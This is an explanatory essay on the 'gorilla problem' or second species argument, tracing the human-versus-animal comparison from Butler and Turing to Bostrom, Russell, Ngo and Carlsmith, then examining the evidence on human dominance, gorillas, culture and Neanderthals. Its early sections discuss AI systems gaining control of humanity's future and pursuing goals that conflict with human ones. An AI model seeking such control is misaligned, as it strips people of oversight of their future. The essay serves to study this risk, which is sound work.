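# Human Dominance on Earth and AI Systems That Surpass Humans in Specific Abilities

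## The comparison and the argument built on it

Whether gorillas survive depends mostly on human decisions about how much forest to clear, whether to allow hunting and how much to spend on reserves. Much the same is true of most other large wild animals. Humans dominate these animals in the sense that, when human and animal interests conflict, humans can deliberately determine what happens to the animals, but the animals cannot deliberately determine what happens to humans.

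Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) attribute this dominance to human intelligence, and argue that if people build AI systems more able than themselves, they could end up in the position gorillas are in now. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this worry the gorilla problem. The researcher Richard Ngo named the reasoning behind it the second species argument, because humans would become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Both names are recent, but the comparison of humans under machines to animals under humans is more than 160 years old.

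### History of the comparison

In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection, and predicted that they would follow man "in the supremacy of the earth". He argued that people were steadily giving machines a power of self-regulation that would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race", and that people would eventually stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to people. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters because they would need people to feed, repair and build them, at least until they could reproduce on their own. The letter is partly a joke. Butler ends it by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once,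 and adds that if this is already impossible, the servitude has begun.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed the subject in two 1951 BBC radio talks, both quoted in *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023). In one, Turing said that even if people could keep thinking machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, humans "as a species" would still feel greatly humbled. He compared the danger to being superseded "by the pig or the rat", but said that nobody worries about pigs because they would need millions of years, whereas machines might do it within a thousand. In the other talk, he said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Historians have disagreed over how seriously to take these remarks. Gonçalves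 reads them as satire aimed at intellectuals who guarded their own power, but thinks Turing did believe such machines were possible.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, added a reason to expect the gap between machines and people to keep growing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he held that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes this definition in *Superintelligence* (2014). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would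 be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Bostrom's own book uses gorillas for the comparison. "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains", Bostrom writes, and humans owe their position to those brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would similarly come to depend on a machine superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Bostrom points out that humans do have one advantage, because they make the first move.

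A year later, in the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Bostrom used chimpanzees to answer the common claim that people could simply switch a dangerous machine off. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, and chimpanzees had reason to stop humanity early on. Bostrom asked why they had not flicked humanity's off switch, and pretended to choke to show that humans have one. His answer was that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would be better at this than humans are.

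Russell wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably now wish they had not. The book *Human Compatible* (2019) named this idea the gorilla problem. A Cato Institute review quotes the book as saying that the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the human lineage around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond the one "we [humans] deign to allow". The gorilla problem is the question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are.

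The comparison had mostly been a vivid paragraph in longer works until Ngo (2020) made it the subject of a whole work, *AGI safety from first principles*. Ngo was dissatisfied with the existing arguments about AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle roughly the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can) and tried to rebuild them from the ground up. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, went further in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), breaking the worry into six premises, giving each a rough probability and multiplying them. This gave about a 5% chance that by 2070 AI systems out of human control would permanently disempower humanity, with catastrophic results. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the figure to more than 10%.

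Carlsmith does not base that estimate on the chimpanzee comparison, which the same report calls suggestive but far from airtight. However, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a reference page by Katja Grace and others, quotes a 2024 text in which Carlsmith says the species comparison ("Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans") is often the one to use when there are only two sentences to explain the risk from AI.

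The comparison remains in use. InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026) reports that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark told an interviewer in October 2026 that people should think of superintelligent AI as a new species, since it could preserve its own complexity and copy itself. Tegmark asked whether humans would still be in charge of the Earth afterwards, and if not, why they should agree to it. People keep horses because they find them useful or like them, and they destroy ants that get in the way. Butler had assumed that machines would need people, but Tegmark's robots could clear the land, build the factories and make more robots without them. If the robots wanted to cover California with data centres, the residents would be an obstacle.

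### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans control the fate of other species.
2. They do so because of their cognitive abilities.
3. AI systems will exceed humans in the abilities concerned.
4. Exceeding humans in those abilities brings control.
5. AI systems with that control would not use it as humans wish.

The conclusion is that humans would lose the decisive say over their future.

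Premises 1 and 2 are about animals and people, and the evidence for them comes from ecology, anthropology and the study of evolution. Premise 3 is a forecast about technology. Premise 4 extends the first two to machines: if superior abilities gave humans control over gorillas, they would also give AI systems control over humans. Premise 5 needs separate support because the comparison with gorillas provides little evidence for it. People build AI systems and try to choose their goals, whereas gorillas had no such influence over what humans would want. If people succeeded, very capable machines might run much of the world and still do what people asked.

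Published versions divide the argument differently. AI Impacts uses three steps: human dominance comes mainly from superior cognitive ability; if another "species" appeared with greater cognitive ability, humans would lose control and the future would lose most of its value; and AI will be that species. The second step combines premises 4 and 5, so a reader who accepts that capable machines would gain control also appears to accept that they would use it badly.

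Ngo separates those two questions. The version in *AGI safety from first principles* starts from human control of the world and claims that four things each have a significant chance of happening without a concerted effort to prevent them: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will gain control of humanity's future. The list of five premises has no separate premise for the claim about agents. That claim belongs partly to premise 4, since a system without goals would be unlikely to try to take control, and partly to premise 5, since only a system with goals can have the wrong ones.

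In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranks the four claims by confidence, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Ngo is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, and next most confident that such AIs would gain control. Ngo is less sure that their goals would conflict with human ones, and least sure that they would be agents with large-scale goals, partly because the reasoning about goals may lean too much on the human case. Ngo still thinks it would be unsafe to ignore the argument, and borrows an analogy from Russell. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but it would still make sense to put a great deal of work into preparing.

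Premises 3 to 5 concern AI systems, and discussions of them often use four technical terms. An AI *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand. *Training* is the process that sets those numbers. The developer runs the model on many examples or practice tasks, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the results on a measure the developer has chosen. In the 2015 talk, Bostrom contrasted training with the older approach to AI, in which programmers entered each item of knowledge themselves and you "got out only what you put in". Developers today choose the examples and the measure, then have to test the model to find out what it has learned.

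An *agent* is a system that makes and carries out plans towards an objective, guided by a model of how the world works. Carlsmith gives the example of a person who wants to go to New York, so they buy a plane ticket, check when the flight leaves and get up early to pack. An AI agent does the same kind of thing using software or machinery.

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its makers or users intend. *Alignment* refers both to this property and to the work of achieving it. Ngo calls a system misaligned if it pursues outcomes that are undesirable by human standards, at the expense of human goals. Such a system need not be malicious or conscious. Russell is concerned about a machine that is extremely good at reaching a goal different from the one people had in mind. Russell traces this point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who cannot effectively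 interfere with a machine had better be quite sure they have given it the right purpose.

### Better at everything, or better at some things

Premise 3 does not specify how many abilities AI systems would have to exceed humans in. In the strong version of the argument, they exceed humans in all or nearly all abilities. Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's superintelligence fit this version, as does Tegmark's description of a species that surpasses people in every sphere. In the weaker version, AI systems exceed humans in some abilities and are level or behind in others. Carlsmith's report uses a version of this kind, since one of its conditions for a dangerous system is that it outperforms the best humans on "some set of tasks" that bring significant power when done very well, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Ngo's wording falls somewhere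 between the two because it refers to the types of task by which humans maintain their control, however many there are.

The animal comparison allows for one species to dominate another without surpassing it in every ability. Humans came to dominate chimpanzees despite being much weaker physically, so strength alone would have been a poor predictor of the outcome. Some advantages evidently mattered far more than others.

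The weaker version is more pressing because it does not depend on a machine that can do everything. In 2021 Carlsmith listed calculation, game-playing and image recognition among the tasks at which artificial systems had approached or passed human ability, and the list has grown considerably since. Companies, governments and private users now have to decide what to hand over to systems that outperform them at some tasks and fail at others. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, or a century away, cannot dismiss the weaker version for that reason.

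The weaker version is also much harder to judge. On the strong version, it hardly matters which abilities bring power, because the machines surpass people in every cognitive ability. On the weaker version, the answer depends on which abilities the machines lead in, by how much, and what people can still do with the abilities in which they remain ahead. AI Impacts gives the extreme case of calculators, which are better at sums than any human being but dominate nobody. Many possible systems lie between the calculator and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and the comparison with gorillas is little help in placing them. Humans are ahead of gorillas in language, planning, invention and large-scale cooperation all at once, so human dominance does not reveal which of these advantages was decisive, or whether one or two would have been enough. Carlsmith allows in a footnote that the broader picture,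 in which building agents much more intelligent than humans amounts to playing with fire, may require AI to take over more of human thinking than the report's own condition demands.

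## What human dominance consists of

Premise 1 of the argument is that humans control the fate of other species. People often express this by calling humans the dominant species on Earth, but "dominant species" can mean at least four things: the most abundant species, the one with the largest effect on its surroundings, the one that lasts longest, or the one that can decide what happens to the others. The comparison with gorillas depends on the last meaning. Humans rank low on abundance and very high on ecological impact, and it is too early to say how they rank on persistence.

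### Abundance

Ecologists compare the abundance of very different organisms by biomass, the total mass of all living members of a group. They often count only the carbon, so that differences in water content don't distort the comparison. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) draws on hundreds of studies and estimates that all life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon.

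| Group | Biomass (gigatonnes of carbon) |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Arthropods (insects, crustaceans and their relatives) | about 1 |
| Fish | 0.7 |
| Viruses | 0.2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

Humans make up about 0.01 per cent of this total. Bacteria outweigh them roughly a thousandfold, and a single species of Antarctic krill weighs about as much as humanity. Some scientists therefore deny that humans dominate. Robert Sternberg of Cornell University told Live Science that humans only imagine they dominate the Earth and that bacteria really do. The entomologist Mark Moffett told the same outlet that ants already control the planet, "under our feet", and weigh at least as much as people. The 2018 census does not settle whether ants weigh that much, because it gives only a combined figure for all land arthropods, about three times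 the human figure.

Humans and the mammals they keep far outweigh wild mammals. In 2023 Lior Greenspoon and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science estimated the total weight of livestock at about 630 million tonnes, humans at 390 million, wild marine mammals at 40 million and wild land mammals at 20 million. Critics of the study inferred 55 million tonnes for just 158 wild species from local population densities, which is still less than a tenth of the weight of livestock. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues answered in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that this method produces unreasonably high animal numbers, with about 85% of the weight in ten species.

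The imbalance is recent. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850, roughly the same as humans and domestic mammals together. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while humans and domestic mammals weigh 1.1 billion. The underlying paper, *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), gives a more cautious estimate of the decline in wild mammals, more than half, and notes that the historical estimates rest on limited data.

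Weight is not a good measure of control. According to Our World in Data, cattle account for 38% of all mammal biomass and humans for 36%, but cattle do not dominate people, and there are so many of them because people breed them.

### Ecological impact

A species can transform its surroundings even if its total mass is small. One measure of the human effect is the share of net primary production, the carbon that plants add each year by growing, that people use or prevent. In *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century*, Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) added the plant matter that people harvest or burn to the growth lost where fields and buildings have replaced natural vegetation. They divided the total by the growth that undisturbed natural vegetation would have produced. The human share was 13% in 1910 and 25% in 2005, and farming accounted for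 about 85% of it. If past trends continued, the share would reach only 27 to 29% by 2050, but a large expansion of energy crops could raise it to 44%.

People have also altered most of the world's vegetated land. Krausmann and colleagues put the share at about three-quarters, and *Circling the drain*, a 2022 review of the extinction crisis, puts it at 70%. Livestock production alone occupies more than a quarter of the whole land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions* (2024).

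Large-scale extinctions began before farming. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out, more than 178 species according to Ritchie (2021). Bar-On and colleagues write that human activity contributed to this loss. The amount of animal life beforehand is very uncertain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* (2023) criticises the media and environmental groups for ignoring that. *Circling the drain* counts slightly under 700 vertebrate species as extinct or extinct in the wild over the past 520 years, and adds that many more species, especially small invertebrates, must have vanished unrecorded. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* (2023) puts recent extinctions at 100 to 1,000 times the background rate of 0.1 to 1 extinction per million species per year.

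Much of this damage was a side effect. The hunters who helped kill off mammoths and giant ground sloths probably didn't know they were driving species to extinction, and few farmers clear a forest to wipe out the beetles living there.

Cyanobacteria are an even clearer example of impact without control. These microbes release oxygen through photosynthesis, and over a very long period that oxygen changed the atmosphere. All later oxygen-breathing life depended on that change, as Klotz points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026). Humans have not yet changed the planet as much. But cyanobacteria did not intend the change and could not have foreseen or stopped it. Gorillas depend on humans in a different way, because people who know how a new road or a hunting ban would affect gorillas can decide for or against it.

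### Persistence

In an August 2026 paper, David Klotz of the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart argues against the belief that general intelligence, meaning flexible problem-solving across all kinds of task, is the most powerful adaptation evolution has produced. He questions its value by pointing out, for example, that cyanobacteria have existed for around three billion years.

Klotz thinks that belief rests on circular reasoning, because people judge a species' success by its technology, culture and control of the environment, which are the things general intelligence is good at producing. Klotz proposes judging success by how long a lineage lasts before going extinct, because this measure does not favour any kind of mind. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years and crocodilians about 250 million, compared with roughly 300,000 years for *Homo sapiens*.

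Mass extinctions provide a second line of evidence. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small animals with broad diets, often living in burrows or in water, and palaeontologists do not list intelligence among the traits that helped. Klotz also cites a 2016 study which found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they breed more slowly. Humans also seem to be the only species that has created threats to its own existence, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics, and they did so within about 10,000 years of inventing agriculture. Klotz concludes that the long-term value of general intelligence is unproven and might be negative. On this view, general intelligence is itself a source of danger, so even a well-aligned AGI could be dangerous.

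Klotz concedes that the human record is too short to prove anything either way, and that only surviving lineages are available for comparison. Klotz also concedes that people can pass on knowledge about dangers, and that an intelligent species, unlike horseshoe crabs, might one day deflect an asteroid. Another problem is that Klotz compares whole groups with a single species. Crocodilians are an order containing many species, most of them extinct. The comparable group for humans would be the primates, which have existed for more than 50 million years.

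The argument does not refute premise 1. Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant and that general intelligence brings extraordinary power. Horseshoe crabs belong to an old lineage, but that gives them no control over whether people build on the beaches where they breed. Klotz's evidence is relevant to how long human control might last, since a species could control others completely for a few thousand years and then destroy itself.

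### Control over mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas live in only two places. One is the Virunga Massif, a range of volcanoes where the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), Rwanda and Uganda meet. The other is Uganda's Bwindi forest, together with the Sarambwe reserve in the DRC. The Virunga population was at its lowest known level in 1981, with 242 animals, according to CGIAR's *Critically endangered mountain gorilla population grows despite threats to forest habitat* (2018). The two populations together numbered fewer than 620 in the 1980s.

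That total comes from Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), which describes an assessment led by Senckenberg researcher Jessi Junker for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). The experts examined habitat loss, the spread of farming, mining, armed conflict and disease as the major threats to eastern gorillas. Poaching is another threat, although Space Daily's *Rwanda's mountain gorillas now face habitat loss as their defining problem* (2026) describes the shortage of forest as the harder problem in Rwanda today. People either cause these threats or, as with disease, can make them much worse.

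Mountain gorilla numbers rose again under protection. The Virunga population grew from about 480 in 2010 to 604 in the 2015–2016 survey. UC Davis News' *Mountain Gorilla Numbers on the Rise* reports that surveyors found 400 gorillas in Bwindi and Sarambwe in 2011 and at least 459 in 2018. The later count brought the world total to 1,063, and in 2018 the IUCN moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered". The geneticist Katerina Guschanski has cautioned that the counts may not be accurate.

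IGCP (2025), a coalition of three conservation organisations, announced another survey of Bwindi and Sarambwe for 2025. On 30 September 2026, Joward Baluku, a wildlife officer at Uganda's tourism ministry, said that preliminary data from a recently completed census showed further growth, but that the final results were not ready. Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), which published the interview, still gives 1,063 as the world total.

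Senckenberg credits the recovery to decades of work by park staff and vets, and to cooperation between the three countries and with local communities. Baluku adds that people living near the gorillas receive part of the tourism income, so they now see the animals less as a threat and more as a livelihood.

The other subspecies, Grauer's gorilla, lives in the eastern DRC, where conflict and mining make protection much harder. Its numbers have fallen by roughly 60% in about 20 years, to fewer than 7,000, although they have stayed fairly stable in two areas that local communities help protect. On the IUCN's recovery scale, where 100% means a fully recovered population, mountain gorillas score 25% and Grauer's gorillas 15%. Senckenberg expects that both subspecies could quickly lose their gains if people stopped protecting them.

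Human dominance can therefore take the form of harm, neglect or care. Poachers and people who clear the forest harm gorillas. Neglect is more common. A visitor passes on an infection, militias fight near a park, or emissions from distant countries change the climate and therefore the plants that gorillas eat. Most of the people responsible never think about gorillas. Rangers and vets care for them. Gorillas cannot ask for a larger park, turn visitors away, or replace the money if tourists stop coming. A gorilla in a well-run park depends on human decisions as much as one in a war zone, so the recovery showed human dominance as much as the decline did.

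Dominance is an ability that people have whether or not they use it. Their dominance over gorillas therefore includes cases of neglect, such as when park visitors infect the animals unintentionally. People could close the parks to visitors tomorrow, an option the gorillas don't have.

### The limits of human control

People have much less control over small, fast-breeding organisms. Rats live almost everywhere on land, and although people can clear them from a building or a small island, nobody knows how to eradicate them worldwide. Mosquitoes have survived more than a century of draining and spraying. People have eradicated smallpox, but most other human viruses still circulate. These organisms don't dominate people either, because they cannot plan, even though a virus can kill millions.

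Premise 1 is therefore too broad. It is true of gorillas and most other large wild animals, but not of many insects and microbes. This matters for the comparison with AI because humans are large and breed slowly, like gorillas, but like rats they are numerous, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. A population of more than eight billion with these rat-like traits could be hard to exterminate. The same traits would do less to protect human control over the future, since rats thrive in cities they do not control.

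People can destroy even large animal populations more easily than they can restore them. Wild marine mammals weighed about 130 million tonnes in 1850, before industrial whaling sharply reduced them. Governments stopped most of the hunting when they banned commercial hunting of great whales in 1986, but they could not control how quickly the whales recovered. The total weight of wild marine mammals today is only about 40 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science.

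### A definition of dominance

As in the opening comparison with gorillas, *dominance* here means one group's ability to deliberately decide what happens to others when their interests conflict. Its degree depends on which groups are compared, so humans can dominate gorillas almost completely and mosquitoes hardly at all. Numbers, biomass and ecological impact are not part of the definition, so AI systems would not dominate people merely by being numerous or using a large share of the world's electricity.

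One main limit of the definition is that it treats each group as if it acted together, which humans seldom do. "Humans decide" often means that some humans decide, or that millions of separate decisions add up to a result nobody wanted. In the eastern DRC, the government, armed groups, miners, farmers and rangers want different things, and what happens to the gorillas depends on who prevails. The climate is an example of the second case, since no person or government chose its present state.

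The definition also excludes harm that nobody intends. When cyanobacteria added oxygen to the air, they made much of the planet uninhabitable for microbes that oxygen poisons, but they did not dominate those microbes in this sense. Technology that cannot plan could likewise cause a catastrophe for people, and premise 1 would not apply to it.

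## Why humans came to dominate other species

According to premise 2, humans control other species because of their cognitive abilities. At least three explanations fit this premise. Individual humans may be better at solving problems than individual animals. Humans may owe their position to cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. Or the decisive advantage may be that humans cooperate in very large groups, even with strangers.

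These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different requirements for a machine to dominate humans the way humans came to dominate gorillas.

### Individual intelligence

Human brains are roughly three times the size of other great apes' brains. The simplest explanation of human success is that a bigger brain improves every kind of thinking, so humans remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) called this the general intelligence hypothesis and tested it against the cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to the second hypothesis, humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and children use those skills to acquire most of what makes human thinking distinctive.

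If humans have more general intelligence, children too young for school should beat apes by a similar margin at every kind of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should do about as well as apes at dealing with objects but much better at dealing with other minds.

The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward while the experimenter moved it, involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

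| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees were far better at using the stick. On the social tasks, the children scored about twice as high as either ape species, with the widest gap in learning from a demonstration.

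This is good evidence against a uniform human advantage, but the children also did better on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They also concede that different tests could have given different results. Humans designed and ran all the tests, although earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that apes did worse because the experimenter was human.

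Another difficulty is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and still had most of their mental development ahead of them. We can't infer from a tie at that age how an adult human who had never learned anything from other people would compare with an adult chimpanzee, and no ethical experiment could test this.

Other animals have since taken versions of the same tests. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons performed about as well as the apes. Ravens did too, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. None of these species controls the others, so differences in whatever the tests measure have not determined which animals dominate.

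Individual intelligence and social learning may also have evolved together. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two species in zoos, where conditions were similar for both, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that a species with more to learn from others comes under pressure to evolve a better brain, which then also helps its members when they are alone.

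### Cumulative culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the best-known case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). His examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, the home of the Yandruwandha people. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later prepared nardoo themselves without following the full local method, and grew weaker even as they ate it. Both died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. In the Arctic, the crews of John Franklin's two ships all died after ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the 1840s, although Inuit families had long lived in the region.

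The explorers had ordinary human brains and were strongly motivated, but they could not work out in months what local people had learned over many generations. These are individual stories, and Franklin's men were also ill and far more numerous than a typical Inuit band. Even so, the stories make it hard to believe that raw problem-solving explains how people came to live almost everywhere on land.

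Henrich also proposes a feedback loop, summarised by a contributor to the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Techniques such as cooking let people get by with smaller stomachs and feed larger brains. Larger brains could hold more culture, and more culture made a large brain more valuable. On this account, humans are cleverer than apes partly because their ancestors already had culture worth learning.

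If knowledge accumulates as people copy each other, larger populations should have better technology, since they have more inventors and are less likely to lose a skill when an expert dies. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) tested this on fishing and shellfish-gathering tools from ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted each tool's working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1 and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Island groups with smaller populations had fewer and simpler tools. Kline and Boyd concluded that populations with similar cognitive abilities may leave very different archaeological records.

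Later tests have given conflicting results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, a 2013 study of farming and herding groups, found the same relationship, even after accounting for the risk of food shortages. Among hunter-gatherers, however, that risk predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a review in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support the population-size hypothesis. Read (2012) disputed the hypothesis in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, using data that included Oceania.

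The standard example of technological loss is also in doubt. Tasmanians supposedly lost much of their technology after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites an archaeological review which found that they stopped making simple bone tools but went on to make more complex things, including clothes and canoes. It also describes an experiment in which successive groups of participants made paper planes after seeing designs by one, two or four earlier participants. The planes flew further over time only when participants saw a single design. Those who saw more designs had better ones available, but may have had too much to remember to copy selectively.

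Population size therefore does not reliably predict a population's technology. This weakens one prediction of the cultural explanation, but not the basic observation that people depend on techniques they could not have invented alone.

Some animals are closer to cumulative culture than biologists once thought. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported that chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary failed to solve a puzzle box in three months, but that several learned to do so from companions the researchers had trained. Alice Bridges and colleagues reported the same year that bumblebees could learn to solve a two-step puzzle from a trained bee, although none had solved it alone. In both experiments, though, the demonstrators had learned the solution from humans. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, in that it seems able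 to keep improving, whereas animal traditions can improve for a while and then stop.

### Large-scale cooperation

Humans cooperate with more unrelated strangers than any other large animal does. For example, a mountain gorilla reserve depends on rangers, vets, tourists, donors and officials in three countries, most of whom will never meet.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, traces this to what he calls shared intentionality, people's ability to share a goal and a plan for reaching it. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* notes that researchers usually identify widespread cooperation as the benefit of this ability. The paper adds that natural selection cannot look ahead, so the usefulness of cooperation today does not explain why the ancestors of humans became more cooperative and the ancestors of chimpanzees did not.

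Cooperation and culture are hard to separate as causes of human dominance. Strangers can work together because they share a language, laws, money and written records, all of which earlier generations developed. Ants cooperate without that inheritance and achieve far less. Their colonies can be enormous and highly organised, but a colony cannot decide to drain a lake or protect a forest. Large-scale cooperation probably better explains how people use their knowledge than how they acquired it.

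### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a hard case for all three explanations. They had brains about as large as those of modern humans and lived across Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of modern humans arriving in Europe. If modern humans won because they were more intelligent, this would be the closest thing to a second example of intelligence leading to dominance. It would also be stronger evidence than the gorilla example, because Neanderthals and modern humans were so alike.

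For decades many archaeologists believed that Neanderthals disappeared because they were inferior to modern humans. Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, reviewed 11 explanations for the disappearance, most of which relied on some inferiority, such as in language, weapons, diet, inventiveness or the size of social networks. They compared Neanderthal remains only with those of modern humans who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, to avoid crediting modern humans with things invented after Neanderthals disappeared. They concluded that none of the explanations had adequate archaeological support.

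Some researchers took the complex adhesives that early modern humans made in southern Africa about 70,000 years ago as a sign of abstract reasoning. But Neanderthals were making glue from birch bark from around 200,000 years ago, by heating the bark to between 340 and 400°C while keeping air out. They also ate fish, birds, rabbits and plants as well as large game, and wore eagle claws as ornaments. Modern humans did not always prevail over Neanderthals, either. They lived in the eastern Mediterranean between about 130,000 and 80,000 years ago, but the only known fossils there from the next 30,000 years or so are Neanderthal.

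Villa and Roebroeks propose instead that larger numbers of modern humans gradually absorbed a small Neanderthal population by interbreeding. People outside Africa still get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Villa and Roebroeks compare this absorption to the spread of the first farmers from the Near East into Europe about 7,500 years ago. Those farmers largely displaced the local hunter-gatherers, but researchers don't attribute this to the farmers being born more intelligent.

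Archaeology is limited here because a difference in grammar or planning might leave no trace in stone or bone. Villa and Roebroeks, for instance, accept that modern humans may have brought bows or spear-throwers with them, and their only objection is that no solid evidence supports the idea. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* describes the view of the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer, who agrees that new finds have narrowed the gap between Neanderthals and modern humans but thinks they have not closed it.

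Most specialists now give population size more weight than cognitive ability in explaining why the Neanderthals disappeared. In *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) asked 216 respondents, most of them academic researchers, to rate possible causes from 0 to 6. Small population size had the highest average score (4.44), followed by modern humans' social advantages (3.19), technological advantages (2.60) and cognitive advantages (2.19), although opinions on the last three varied widely. The survey measures opinion, and population size is only a partial explanation. If modern humans were more numerous because they shared food or knowledge over wider networks, then culture and cooperation were underlying causes.

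Genetic research since then has not settled the question. In April 2026 Kuta, in *What Killed the Neanderthals?*, reported on research suggesting that the extinction was partly due to a lack of genetic diversity, because most late Neanderthals descended from a single lineage that survived a cold period. A few months later, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* reported no significant rise in harmful gene variants among some of the last Neanderthals in that region. Day (2026), in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, adds that the 27 individuals in the study came from Belgium and France and showed almost no sign of mating between close relatives. This does not rule out genetic problems in other regions, but inbreeding no longer looks like a general explanation.

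*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) shows that modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals without any advantage. In the model, small groups of modern humans keep joining Neanderthal populations and replace almost all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years. That is much longer than the few thousand years the two groups overlapped in Europe, so the model shows that Neanderthals could have disappeared this way but does not establish that they did.

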